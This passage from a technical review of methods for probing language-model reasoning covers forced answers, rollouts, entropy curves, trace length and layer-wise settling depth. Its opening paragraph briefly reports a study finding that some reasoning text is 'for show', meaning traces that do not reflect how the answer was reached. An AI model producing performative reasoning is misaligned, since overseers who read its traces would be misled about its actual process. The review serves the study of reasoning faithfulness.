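In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek-R1 671B. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, forced answers predicted the model's final answer with high accuracy from the start of the trace. The researchers take this as a sign that some of the text is for show. On GPQA-Diamond, the predictions started near chance and improved gradually.

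Open-ended answers usually span several tokens, so researchers often estimate the distribution by sampling many forced answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) suggests that a single pass could replace this sampling. For a model that forecasts events, one pass before any reasoning gave almost the same distribution as sampling did (*r* = 0.982). However, the forced answer matched the model's most common answer after free reasoning on only 67% of the questions.

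Formatting can distort forced answers. In experiments by Ballon and colleagues, Qwen3-8B often put its answer in a LaTeX box while still reasoning. This pushed the forced answer toward "A" and caused measured accuracy to drop substantially between the 90% mark and the end of the trace.

### Letting the model finish

In a rollout, the model instead continues reasoning from the same partial trace until it reaches an answer. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that rollouts are necessary because any one trace is a single sample from the many the model could have written. If eight rollouts from step 3 all end in 408, the answer was probably settled by then. If four end in 398, the model could easily have reached a different answer from the one in its original trace.

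Eight rollouts are a small sample. If the true chance of a correct answer is 50%, the estimate will fall below 25% or above 75% about 7% of the time.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, prove that the chance of finishing with a correct answer, which rollout curves estimate, has no predictable trend within a trace. The exact probability already accounts for everything the later steps might do, so on average the next step doesn't change it. The same argument applies to the probability of every other answer.

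Answer entropy can therefore only fall or stay level on average. Suppose 408 and 398 each have a probability of 50%, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats, and the next step is equally likely to raise either one to 90% and lower the other to 10%. The average probability of 408 is still 50%, but entropy drops to 0.33 nats either way. As long as the rollouts use the same settings as the original trace, the method itself should produce a general decline, even in traces that end in a wrong answer. Probabilities from forced answers don't have to stay constant on average, so they can drift in a predictable direction.

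### Why the two methods disagree

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, applied both methods to the same partial traces. They kept only the first 10% of each trace that Qwen3-32B wrote for MATH-500. For 70% of the problems, at least six of eight rollouts reached the right answer, but only 34% of the forced answers were right. The difference shrank to less than 5 percentage points with 70% of the trace.

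One problem was to calculate 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. All eight rollouts got it right, but the forced answer was 50. In another, the model had to start from 1, apply the function 2ˣ four times and take the square root, which gives 256. All eight rollouts got this right too, but the forced answer was 4, the value after two of the four applications.

Wang and Zhu attribute the gap to the words that force the answer, which push the model into text that it wouldn't have written by itself. The wording does affect the gap, which was 39 to 45 points with phrases that led into a boxed answer and 56 to 94 points with other phrases. But much of the gap probably exists because the model hasn't done the calculation yet. After "17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4", a model that has to answer immediately must do two multiplications and a sum without writing anything down. In a rollout, it can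 write 340 and 68 first.

Successful rollouts are weak evidence for the claim in the paper's subtitle, that models know the answer before they can say it. Qwen3-32B solved 82% of the problems in an ordinary run, so most rollouts from the first tenth of a trace would succeed even if that tenth contained nothing useful.

The two methods also identify different steps as important. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model, sampling 100 forced answers and 100 rollouts at each sentence. Forced answers changed most after sentences that performed a calculation, while rollouts changed most after sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work. A calculation gives the model a number it can use immediately, but an earlier plan may already have made that calculation inevitable.

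In one trace, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits needs four bits, which gives 20. That is one too many, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. At sentence 13, the model set out to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and the share of rollouts that reached 19 rose sharply. Forced answers did not show this change, because the model had chosen a better method but had not yet carried it out.

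Zhou and colleagues separated the two quantities experimentally. They took 90 points at which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B would have answered correctly if forced to answer immediately, and inserted a false statement that the model had made an error and that the correct answer was a different number. Right after the insertion, only 32.2% of forced answers were correct. When the model was allowed to continue, it reached the right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the false statement. The insertion would therefore sharply lower a curve based on forced answers but barely change one based on rollouts.

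Ballon and colleagues saw a similar difference when one model took over another's trace. They selected GPQA-Diamond traces where the first model's forced answer was wrong, and gave the first 20% of each to a second model. The second model was right 21% to 34% of the time if it had to answer immediately and 43% to 68% if it could continue reasoning. With 80% of the trace, the ranges fell to 16% to 25% and 26% to 50%, so the second model recovered less often when it was given more of a bad trace.

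Continuing to reason sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues sampled four rollouts from each of 379 points where the 1.5-billion-parameter model's forced answer was right, and 3.6% of the rollouts ended in a wrong answer. All four rollouts kept the right answer at 348 of the points, so the wrong answers came from the other 31.

Forced answers measure what answer the model would give now, while rollouts measure what answer it will probably reach if it continues. Deciding whether to stop a trace requires both. Zhou and colleagues give the example of two traces that each have a 50% chance of ending correctly. If the forced answer is right 75% of the time in one and 25% in the other, stopping raises accuracy in the first and lowers it in the second, but rollouts alone can't distinguish them.

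### What each method costs

Forced answers take little compute because they are short. Zhou and colleagues request one every 512 tokens and limit each one to 48 tokens, adding at most 384 tokens to a 4,096-token trace.

Rollouts take much more compute. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* that a trace of *K* tokens needs *N*(*K*/*s* + 1) rollouts, with *N* rollouts at each point and *s* tokens between points. A longer trace has more points to test, and the rollouts from its early points are longer. Doubling the length of a trace therefore roughly quadruples the number of tokens generated in rollouts.

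The table compares how much extra text five published set-ups require for one trace. The last two figures are based on an assumed average rollout length of half the trace.

| Set-up | Method | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ballon and colleagues | One forced token at each tenth of the trace | 11 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Forced answer every 512 tokens, 4,096-token trace | Up to 384 |
| Zhao | 5 short rollouts at each of about 5 steps | About 1,300 |
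| Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues | 16 rollouts every 16 tokens, 240-token trace | About 31,000 |
| Bogdan and colleagues | 100 rollouts at each of 144 sentences, 4,208-token trace | About 30 million |

The rollouts can run in parallel, so the delay is smaller than these figures suggest, but the total computation is the same. Boppana and colleagues think thorough resampling takes too much computation for models with hundreds of billions of parameters or for very long traces. This may be why experiments on the largest models in this literature mostly use forced answers or probes.

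### When answer entropy never rises

Zhao tested whether the shape of the answer-entropy curve predicts a correct answer. In an invented example that shows how the test works and what it can miss, a model produces five rollouts at each of four steps.

| Step | Answers | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 18, 9 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 18 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 18, 18, 18, 18, 12 | 0.50 |
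| 4 | 18, 18, 18, 18, 18 | 0 |

A trace passes Zhao's test if its entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next. This trace passes, although the leading answer changes from 12 to 18 between steps 2 and 3.

In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 GSM8K problems, 73.7% of the traces passed. The final answer was correct in 68.8% of the traces that passed and 46.8% of those that didn't, a gap of 21.9 points. The total drop in entropy from the first step to the last did not correlate significantly with correctness (rank correlation −0.06, *p* = 0.31).

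Zhao then ran the test on all of GSM8K and on MATH-500, and also counted how often entropy rose in each trace.

| Rises in entropy | GSM8K traces | Correct | MATH-500 traces | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 898 | 93.2% | 135 | 63.7% |
| 1 | 302 | 86.4% | 173 | 43.4% |
| 2 | 83 | 72.3% | 120 | 24.2% |
| 3 or more | 36 | 63.9% | 72 | 9.7% |

Accuracy was lower with each additional rise on both benchmarks. The accuracy gap between traces that passed and those that failed was 11.5 points on the full GSM8K set and 33.3 points on MATH-500. In the pilot, the size of the largest rise didn't matter among the traces that failed.

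The pilot's low accuracy is hard to explain. The model solved 63% of the 300 pilot problems, but its accuracy on the same benchmark works out to 89.5% in the full run. Chance would account for a difference of only a few points. Zhao notes in the appendix that accuracy was also higher in three repeats with other random seeds, but doesn't explain why. A majority vote over five complete traces raised accuracy on the pilot problems only to 65.3%. Occasional slips would mostly cancel out in a vote, so the cause is more likely to be systematic, such as an unusually hard selection of problems or a fault in how the software extracted answers.

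In the three repeats, the gap was 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 points, an average of 9.1, so the pilot's 21.9 points should not be taken as typical for GSM8K. Gaps in percentage points shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, so the smaller gap doesn't mean the signal was weaker in the full run. The odds of a correct answer were 2.5 times as high for traces that passed as for those that didn't in the pilot, and about 3.1 times as high in the full run.

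A trace can pass the test without a drop in entropy. If all five rollouts agree at every step, the curve stays at zero and the trace passes, as does one whose curve stays at 0.95 nats. This may be why the total drop predicted so little, since an easy problem can have no drop and still end in a right answer.

With only five rollouts, the test also depends heavily on how close the model is to certainty. Suppose the probabilities stay at 90% for one answer and 10% for another throughout a trace of five steps. Random variation in the samples will usually make the estimated entropy rise at least once, so the trace passes only 18% of the time. At 99% and 1%, it passes 82% of the time. Part of the apparent effect of the curve's shape is therefore probably due to its level.

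The limit on rollout length may distort the early part of the curve. Zhao stopped each rollout after 150 tokens and took the last number as its answer. A full trace averaged 235 tokens over about five steps, so around 190 would remain after the first step. Some early rollouts probably ended mid-calculation, and the software would then have recorded an intermediate number as the answer. That would raise entropy at the start and make the curve appear to fall.

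Longer traces have more chances to fail the entropy test. In the pilot, 81.2% of traces with up to three steps passed, compared with 64.7% of those with six or more. Passing still predicted correctness after Zhao adjusted for length, so length doesn't account for the whole effect. But length alone was about as useful on one summary score, which averages the error rate as answers are accepted in order from most to least trusted. The scores, where lower is better, were 0.310 for preferring shorter traces, 0.311 for the entropy test and 0.313 for entropy at the last step. The test did better at one cutoff. When only the most trusted 73.7% of answers were kept, selecting them by the test raised accuracy by 5.8 points, compared with 2.6 points for selecting them by trace length.

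The share of traces that pass also varies with the set-up. In Zhao's pilot, 73.7% of Qwen's traces passed, compared with 39.7% of Mistral-7B's. Cochran cut the traces at blank lines and found that Mistral-7B's passed more often than Qwen's.

### Following the answers instead of their entropy

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues avoid the problem of hidden switches by recording the probability of every answer at each point. They call this sequence an answer-distribution trajectory. One can calculate the entropy curve from the trajectory but can't recover the trajectory from the curve.

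The proof needs only two possible answers, *a* and *b*. In one trace, *a* has a probability of 90% and *b* has 10% at every step. In a second trace, the probabilities are reversed. Entropy is 0.33 nats at every step of both traces, because it doesn't depend on which answer has which probability. Even entropy and the final answer together don't determine the probabilities at each step. A trace that keeps *a* at 10% and *b* at 90% until the last step, then switches them, has the same entropy curve and final answer as the first trace.

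With only two answers, such a switch can go unnoticed only if it happens between two measurements, because a gradual switch would pass through 50% each, where entropy is highest. More frequent measurements would therefore reveal some of the hidden switches, though not all when there are three or more answers.

The researchers describe each trajectory by four properties. The table applies their main measures to the example with 12 and 18.

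| Property | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Effective number of answers (*e* to the power of the entropy), averaged over the steps | 1.72 |
| Revision | Number of changes in the leading answer | 1 |
| Revision | Number of returns to an earlier leading answer | 0 |
| Motion | Total probability that moves between answers | 1.0 |
| Motion | Difference between first and last distributions, divided by total motion | 0.8 |
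| Commitment | Point after which one answer always has at least 80%, as a share of the trace | 0.67 |

Motion at each step is half the sum of the absolute changes in the answers' probabilities since the previous step. In the example, it is 0.2, then 0.6 at the switch, then 0.2. The second motion measure would be 1 if the probabilities had moved directly from their starting values to their final ones. It is lower here because the probability of the answer 12 rose before it fell.

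Trajectories also make it possible to sort traces into eight types by how they succeeded or failed. The type depends on when the right answer was the leading one among the rollouts and on the answer the original trace gave.

| Result of the trace | Type | When the right answer leads |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Stable success | Throughout |
| Correct | Rescue | Not at the start, but at the end |
| Correct | Detour success | At the start and end, but not throughout |
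| Correct | Fragile success | Not at the end |
| Incorrect | Never discovered | Never |
| Incorrect | Escape | At the start, but not at the end |
| Incorrect | Failed rescue | Only in between |
| Incorrect | Stochastic miss | At the end |

The example is a rescue if the right answer is 18 and an escape if it is 12, but the entropy curve is the same in both cases.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues measured trajectories for sixteen open models with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters on GSM8K, algebra problems from MATH, and two other sets of school-level questions. Models with similar accuracy could have very different mixtures of the eight types. Even when two models had nearly the same entropy curve on the same question, they could differ in which answer was leading and in how they succeeded or failed, so the gap in the proof also occurs in practice. Only one of the sixteen models, a 7-billion-parameter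 version of DeepSeek-R1, was trained for long reasoning, and the 600-token limit probably cut many of its traces short.

Differences between traces from the same model on the same benchmark made up about half of the total variance in motion per step, two-thirds in the effective number of answers and almost nine-tenths in returns to an earlier answer. The researchers take this as evidence that the measures capture real differences between individual traces. But each model produced only one trace per question, so the figures also include differences between questions.

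These measurements also include sampling noise. If two answers each have a probability of 50% and nothing changes, two sets of 16 rollouts will still differ by 0.14 on average, which counts as motion. That is substantial compared with the standard deviation of motion per step across all the traces, which was 0.29. Noise can also create false changes in the leading answer when two answers are nearly tied.

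On average, the most accurate combinations of model and benchmark had fewer answers in contention, changed their leading answer less often and settled on an answer earlier than others on the same benchmark. The combinations with the shortest traces showed the opposite pattern. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues conclude that the best pattern depends on whether the goal is accuracy or efficiency. But the short traces averaged 56 tokens and were right only 18.6% of the time, so they look more like failed attempts than efficient reasoning.

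The researchers also compared six base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The trained versions had fewer answers in contention, changed their leading answer less, committed to an answer earlier and were more accurate. Larger models tended to differ from smaller ones in the same ways, but less consistently. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 in four models put more answers in contention and delayed commitment, but its effect on accuracy varied by model. A trajectory therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, so two trajectories are comparable only if their settings match.

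## Does a longer trace mean the model is working harder?

A longer trace means the model has done more computation, but not that the problem required it or that it improved the answer. Reasoning models tend to write more on problems that take people longer. They also tend to write more when an attempt is failing, so a long trace is often a sign of a failing attempt.

### What a token count measures

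A model runs all its layers once to write each token, which researchers call a forward pass. A trace of 2,000 tokens therefore takes about twice as much computation as one of 1,000, or slightly more because each new token also draws on all the earlier ones. The extra passes can be useful because the model can write down an intermediate result, such as the 340 in the multiplication example, and use it later.

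Token counts are harder to compare between models. If two models use all their parameters for every token, generating 1,000 tokens takes about ten times as much computation with 70 billion parameters as with 7 billion. Models also divide text into tokens differently. Most studies therefore compare the lengths of a single model's traces on different problems.

People who treat trace length as effort usually assume that the model uses more computation on harder problems. Testing this requires a separate measure of difficulty, most commonly how long people take to solve each problem.

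### The match with human thinking time

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, timed people on reasoning problems and counted the tokens that reasoning models wrote on the same ones. The published version covered seven kinds of reasoning, up from four in an early version. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new one, took people the most time and models the most tokens.

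According to a summary in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026), the correlation between the time people took and the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged 0.57 within each kind of problem, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Between kinds of problem, the correlation was 0.97, but that figure is based on only seven averages, and much of it may reflect the large gap between simple sums and grid puzzles.

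Such a match could arise because long questions take people longer to read and may also lead models to write more. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, controlled for question length. Abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. Each of the 120 participants answered 40 of the 160 questions. In one question, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and they later have to make something seem like part of the act. Participants who saw this question chose between the better explanation, that Alec's phone had rung during a performance, and a worse one, that Alec had jumped up in front of everyone.

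Arthur chose this task because it is hard to tell how difficult a question is from its form. With syllogisms, a model could learn which forms are hard and write longer traces for them without doing any extra reasoning.

Question length had a correlation of 0.67 with human time. After Arthur controlled for question length, trace length still correlated with human time at between 0.23 and 0.55 for the seven reasoning models. The highest of these correlations accounts for only about 30% of the variation. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached 0.20 when the prompt asked it to work step by step, while DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.33. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.22), so it is unclear how much of the correlation depends on reasoning training.

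The length of a single trace is also a noisy measurement. When Arthur averaged the lengths of 25 sampled traces per question, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B. Arthur attributes the increase to sampling methods that let the models explore several lines of reasoning. But averaging by itself should raise the correlation, because it cancels some of the random variation in length.

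### Objections and replies

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, tested whether the extra tokens contribute to the answer. They varied how much GPT-OSS-120B wrote on six of the original tasks by changing its built-in effort setting and by removing the trace altogether. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. On 12 addition problems, the model wrote about as much for single-digit numbers as for two-digit numbers, although people took longer on the two-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues suggest that training data pair harder problems with longer worked solutions, and that the models may simply reproduce this pattern.

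On easy tasks, accuracy is a limited test of whether longer traces help. Reasoning models already solve nearly all the arithmetic problems in this collection, so longer traces can barely raise accuracy. But removing the trace could still have lowered it. Where it didn't, the model can't have needed most of what it normally writes, so trace length isn't a reliable measure of necessary work.

Hu and Wang also summarize two other letters to the same journal. Dujmović argued that the same problems can require more effort from two systems even if the systems solve them in different ways. Y. Hu argued that the text of a trace may help the model produce later tokens without representing the underlying computation.

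De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is robust and doesn't depend on people and models using the same algorithm. They also argued that a trace, like a person's spoken account of their own thinking, need not be a transparent record of computation. On arithmetic, they said that models do write more as problems get harder, starting from a low minimum. These replies support a more modest claim, that the correlation shows which problems draw long traces, but leave open what the tokens in those traces do.

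### Does training fix how much a model writes?

Hu and Wang ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on six tasks. The correlation between tasks was 0.89 at all three settings, and the average correlation within tasks hardly changed. They conclude that a model learns in training how to divide its tokens among problems, and that the effort setting only limits the total.

The experiment is weak evidence for this because the setting barely changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, the traces were almost the same length at low and high effort. Hu and Wang say in their methods that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if the setting failed to change trace length, but they then treat the small change as support for their account. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive. The Bayes factors, which compare the evidence for an effect with the evidence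 for none, were 0.41 to 0.43, and only values below 0.33 would count as moderate evidence for no effect.

Hu and Wang correlate the logarithm of trace length with the logarithm of human time, so even a setting that tripled the length of every trace would leave the correlations within tasks unchanged. It would only add the same constant to the logarithm of each length.

An earlier experiment that Hu and Wang cite gives better evidence for the role of training. It used models trained to imitate the traces of other reasoning models. These models still wrote long traces, but their average correlation with human time was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. This also counts against the explanation by Vankov and colleagues, because if copying longer solutions to harder problems were enough to produce the match with human time, the imitating models' correlation should have been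 higher.

Still, a habit learned in training can depend on what happens during an attempt. Training might teach a model to write more whenever a question looks hard, or to continue until its answer passes a check. The trace's length depends on how the attempt is going only in the second case, and the experiments with effort settings can't tell the two habits apart.

Hu and Wang also compared harder and easier versions of arithmetic problems, such as sums with and without a carried digit. The models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons, although these were 16 comparisons repeated at three settings that made little difference. Problem length explains some of the results, since three numbers take more tokens to copy out than two. The comparison of sums with and without carrying is more informative because the two versions are nearly the same length. People took significantly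 longer over carrying when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words. GPT-OSS-120B matched this pattern better than the smaller model did.

An exact count of the work a problem requires is a stricter test than human time. In 2025, Palod and colleagues trained models from scratch on records of A\*, a standard search algorithm, solving mazes. The number of operations A\* needs measures exactly how difficult each maze is. The models often wrote very long traces even for mazes with no obstacles, and sometimes failed to reach a solution. Trace length was most clearly related to the number of operations on mazes close to the training set, and only loosely related on mazes unlike those in training, which suggests that the models were recalling familiar patterns. These models learned only from maze traces, so the result may not apply to large models trained on many kinds of problem.

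### Different problems and different attempts

Long traces can be more or less accurate than short ones, depending on whether one compares different problems or different attempts at the same problem. In this invented data set, a model attempts an easy problem and a hard problem four times each.

| Problem | Correct attempts (tokens) | Incorrect attempts (tokens) | Average, correct | Average, incorrect |
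|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 300, 320, 340 | 200 | 320 | 200 |
| Hard | 1,300 | 900, 1,000, 1,100 | 1,300 | 1,000 |
| Both together | All four above | All four above | 565 | 800 |

On each problem, the correct attempts are longer than the incorrect ones. The correlation between length and correctness is 0.96 for the easy problem and 0.88 for the hard one. Pooling the attempts gives a correlation of −0.29, because the hard problem produces both the longest traces and most of the errors. A developer who saw only the pooled figure might cut traces short, even though the shortest attempt at each problem was wrong.

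*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) separated these two kinds of difference in data from people and reasoning models, including the traces that de Varda and colleagues released. On 400 grid puzzles, as in the invented example, people took longer on the puzzles they failed more often, but on the same puzzle, successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones. The two effects largely canceled out in the pooled data.

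The models' failed traces were more than twice as long as their successful ones in the pooled data, but only about 26% longer when compared on the same puzzle. Most of the pooled gap therefore came from differences between puzzles or between models.

Some of the people who failed quickly had probably given up. The fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 edits to the grid, and the slowest quarter had 79. When Wang adjusted for the number of edits, the extra time on successful attempts shrank by about half. Some people also worked for a long time and still failed, so the contrast in the paper's title holds only on average.

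The evidence about models is limited. The four models with the most data solved only about 5% to 20% of the puzzles, so there were few successes to compare. Each model also contributed only one attempt per puzzle, so the comparison is between different models on the same puzzle and can't show whether a particular model's longer attempts at a puzzle are its worse ones.

The pattern also depended on the task. On questions about everyday physical and social situations, the differences went in the same directions as on the grid puzzles, though the difference for people was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.087). On a relational reasoning task, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analyzed the two groups separately, but a joint analysis reversed the result for models. The joint analysis estimated each problem's difficulty mainly from the much larger set of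 human attempts, so a problem that was hard only for models could have distorted the result. Each model also made only five to eight errors on this task.

### Why failed attempts run long

A trace usually ends when the model settles on an answer, which can happen early if the attempt goes well. An attempt that goes badly may include failed checks, abandoned methods and repeated calculations. Wang found signs of this in failed traces. On the grid puzzles, they contained more expressions such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful traces of the same length, and on the relational task they contained more repeated phrases.

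In 2025, Devic and colleagues tested trace length as a measure of confidence, treating shorter traces as more confident. It performed about as well as asking the models to state their confidence, and it remained useful after the researchers adjusted for problem difficulty. They also found that reasoning training changes the relationship between length and accuracy, and that high-entropy tokens play a key role in that relationship. This is probably because words such as "wait" often begin another check or method, so a trace with many of them is both more uncertain and longer.

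In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) asked models to translate items from a logic textbook into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical statements and proofs. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones, the median failed attempt used four to six times as many reasoning tokens as the median successful one. The data cover 694 attempts, with token counts estimated from the number of characters.

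Feng and colleagues conclude that more reasoning would help little on the hard items. But their figures pool attempts at different items, and short items were much easier than long ones. The gap persisted when they grouped items by features such as subject matter, which controls for some differences in difficulty but not those within each group. The model also had a limit of 16,384 reasoning tokens, so some failed attempts may have run out of tokens.

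Other studies also tend to link longer traces with lower accuracy, but the strength of the link varies widely. In a study that compared trace length with settling depth, the correlation between length and accuracy averaged −0.59. *How AI agents search*, which examined models that look up information to answer questions, reports that correct answers had shorter traces in most but not all set-ups, and that the differences were generally small.

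Trace length and accuracy can be negatively correlated even when longer reasoning improves accuracy. Suppose that each 1,000 tokens of reasoning gives a model a 30% chance of finding the right answer, and that it stops as soon as it does. If it hasn't found the answer after 5,000 tokens, it guesses, and the guess is right 10% of the time. Every trace shorter than 5,000 tokens ends in a correct answer, while those that reach 5,000 tokens do so only 37% of the time. Yet making the model guess if it hasn't found the answer after 1,000 tokens would reduce its overall accuracy from 85% to 37%.

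Wang proposes an experiment to measure the effect directly. Researchers would randomly assign different token limits to repeated attempts by the same model at the same problem, then compare accuracy at each limit. If accuracy kept rising with the limit, the extra reasoning would be useful on average, even if the longest traces were usually wrong. If accuracy leveled off while the traces kept growing, the additional tokens would add little.

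### Overthinking

Researchers use "overthinking" for reasoning that continues longer than is useful, but the term can refer to two different situations. In one, the model already has the right answer and keeps checking it. The extra text is mostly wasted, and it occasionally turns the right answer into a wrong one. In the other, the model is still searching for the answer. Feng and colleagues describe long failed attempts as overthinking, but cutting such an attempt short would save computation without making the answer right.

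Overthinking can also lead a model to spend more tokens on easy problems than on hard ones. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports on research in which models did this. That research used a benchmark built from only 40 initial tasks and didn't test proprietary models, so it doesn't establish how common the pattern is.

Token counts alone can't distinguish repeated checking from an unfinished search, but forcing the model to answer partway through can help. Suppose two traces for 17 × 24 are both 1,000 tokens long. If the forced answer in the first trace is 408 from token 200 onward, most of that trace is repetition. If the forced answer in the second keeps changing between 398, 408 and 418, the model is still searching at token 1,000. Both traces took about the same computation, but stopping at token 200 would have been safe only in the first.

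## Can effort be read from the model's layers?

The layers give only limited information about effort. Every token passes through all of them, so researchers measure how late a prediction forms, or how much the model's activations change from layer to layer. Both tend to be higher in correct traces. But they predict correctness little better than trace length or confidence, and a late or large change doesn't necessarily mean a token was hard.

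### How the deep-thinking ratio works

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, treat a token as demanding if its prediction is still changing in the last few layers. Their deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in a trace. They calculate it in four steps:

1. At each layer, the logit lens gives a provisional probability for every possible next token.
2. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far these probabilities are from the final layer's. For two distributions *p* and *q*, it is *H*((*p* + *q*)/2) − *H*(*p*)/2 − *H*(*q*)/2, where *H* is entropy. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they have no tokens in common.
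3. The token's settling depth is the first layer at which this distance is 0.5 or less.
4. A token counts as deep-thinking if it settles in the last part of the network, which starts 85% of the way through the layers.

Chen and colleagues must measure distance in bits rather than nats, the unit used so far, because they also test a threshold of 0.75. The largest possible distance in nats is 0.69, so that threshold would have no effect.

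GPT-OSS-120B has 36 layers, and 85% of 36 is 30.6, so only tokens that settle in layers 31 to 36 count. The table shows invented distances for five tokens near the end of the multiplication example.

| Token | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layer 30 | Layer 33 | Settling depth | Deep-thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 30 | No |
| the | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 9 | No |
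| total | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 19 | No |
| is | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 14 | No |
| 408 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 34 | Yes |

One token in five counts, so the ratio is 20%. "So" is one layer short of counting. If the last part of the network started at 80% of the layers instead of 85%, it would begin at layer 29, "So" would count too, and the ratio would be 40%.

In one answer from GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" often settled at early layers, while the text after "+" or "=" and the answer itself settled at late ones. After the answer "13" first appeared, it settled at progressively earlier layers as the model repeated it. Next-token entropy, by contrast, is highest at connecting words and low within mathematical expressions. A number after an equals sign can be almost certain at the final layer and still settle late, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

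### What counts as settled

The threshold of 0.5 is loose. If the final layer is certain of a token, an earlier layer counts as settled once it gives that token a probability of about 29%. The required probability is about 58% at a threshold of 0.25 and about 10% at 0.75. Chen and colleagues compared the three thresholds using GPT-OSS-20B on GPQA-Diamond, and the link with accuracy was weakest at 0.25. The ratio therefore tracks accuracy better when a layer counts as settled once the token becomes a serious candidate, rather than once the prediction becomes confident.

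A token can also count as settled even if its distance later rises back above the threshold. At each layer, Chen and colleagues take the smallest distance reached so far, which they describe as a strict notion of settling. But this minimum first reaches 0.5 at the same layer as the distance itself, so using it doesn't change the settling depth. In the table, "total" settles at layer 19 although its distance is back up to 0.71 at layer 30. If the distance had to stay below the threshold, "total" would settle between layers 31 and 33, and the ratio would again be 40%.

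The opposite error is possible too. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to models with up to 14 billion parameters as they completed short stories about family relationships. Relationship words such as "nephew" became readable about two-thirds of the way through the layers in every model. The last few layers then spread the probability out again in almost all the models, which the researchers think may improve calibration.

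Suppose layer 24 gives "nephew" a probability of nearly 100%, but the final layer gives it only 20% and divides the rest among other words. The distance at layer 24 is then 0.61, so the token has not yet settled, even though the answer could already be read at that layer. A high deep-thinking ratio may partly reflect late changes in probability like this one.

The choice of distance can even reverse the result. When Chen and colleagues replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure, the correlation with accuracy on AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B changed from 0.87 to −0.70. They suggest that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is numerically unstable. But they kept the threshold at 0.5, which for this measure requires an earlier layer to give a token at least 61% probability when the final layer is certain of it. The comparison therefore changed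 both the distance and the strictness of the threshold, and a stricter threshold had already weakened the correlation in the other test.

Chen and colleagues also misstate the effect of the depth setting. They write that lowering the depth fraction narrows the range of layers that count as deep and so reduces the ratio. Under their formula, lowering the fraction from 0.85 to 0.80 widens that range, so the ratio rises or stays the same.

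### The link with accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested the ratio on four benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, the HMMT 2025 mathematics tournament and GPQA-Diamond. They used GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at three effort settings each, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which makes 32 combinations of model configuration and benchmark. For each combination, they sampled 25 responses per question, sorted the responses into five equal groups by ratio, and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups. They did the same for other measures, including self-certainty, the confidence measure based on the whole next-token distribution.

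| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 |
| Self-certainty | 0.605 |
| Shorter trace | 0.594 |
| Lower entropy | 0.571 |
| Higher mean log-probability | 0.527 |

The ratio had a higher correlation with accuracy than self-certainty did in 20 of the 32 combinations. Its correlation was negative in two combinations, both on AIME 2024: GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort (−0.192) and Qwen3-30B-Thinking (−0.657).

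A summary of *Think Deep, Not Just Long* for the ICML machine-learning conference states that the ratio tracks correct answers far more reliably than length does. That comparison depends on treating longer traces as more likely to be correct. Chen and colleagues regard reversing that assumption as an adjustment made after seeing the results, but a developer can predict errors from a negative correlation just as well as from a positive one.

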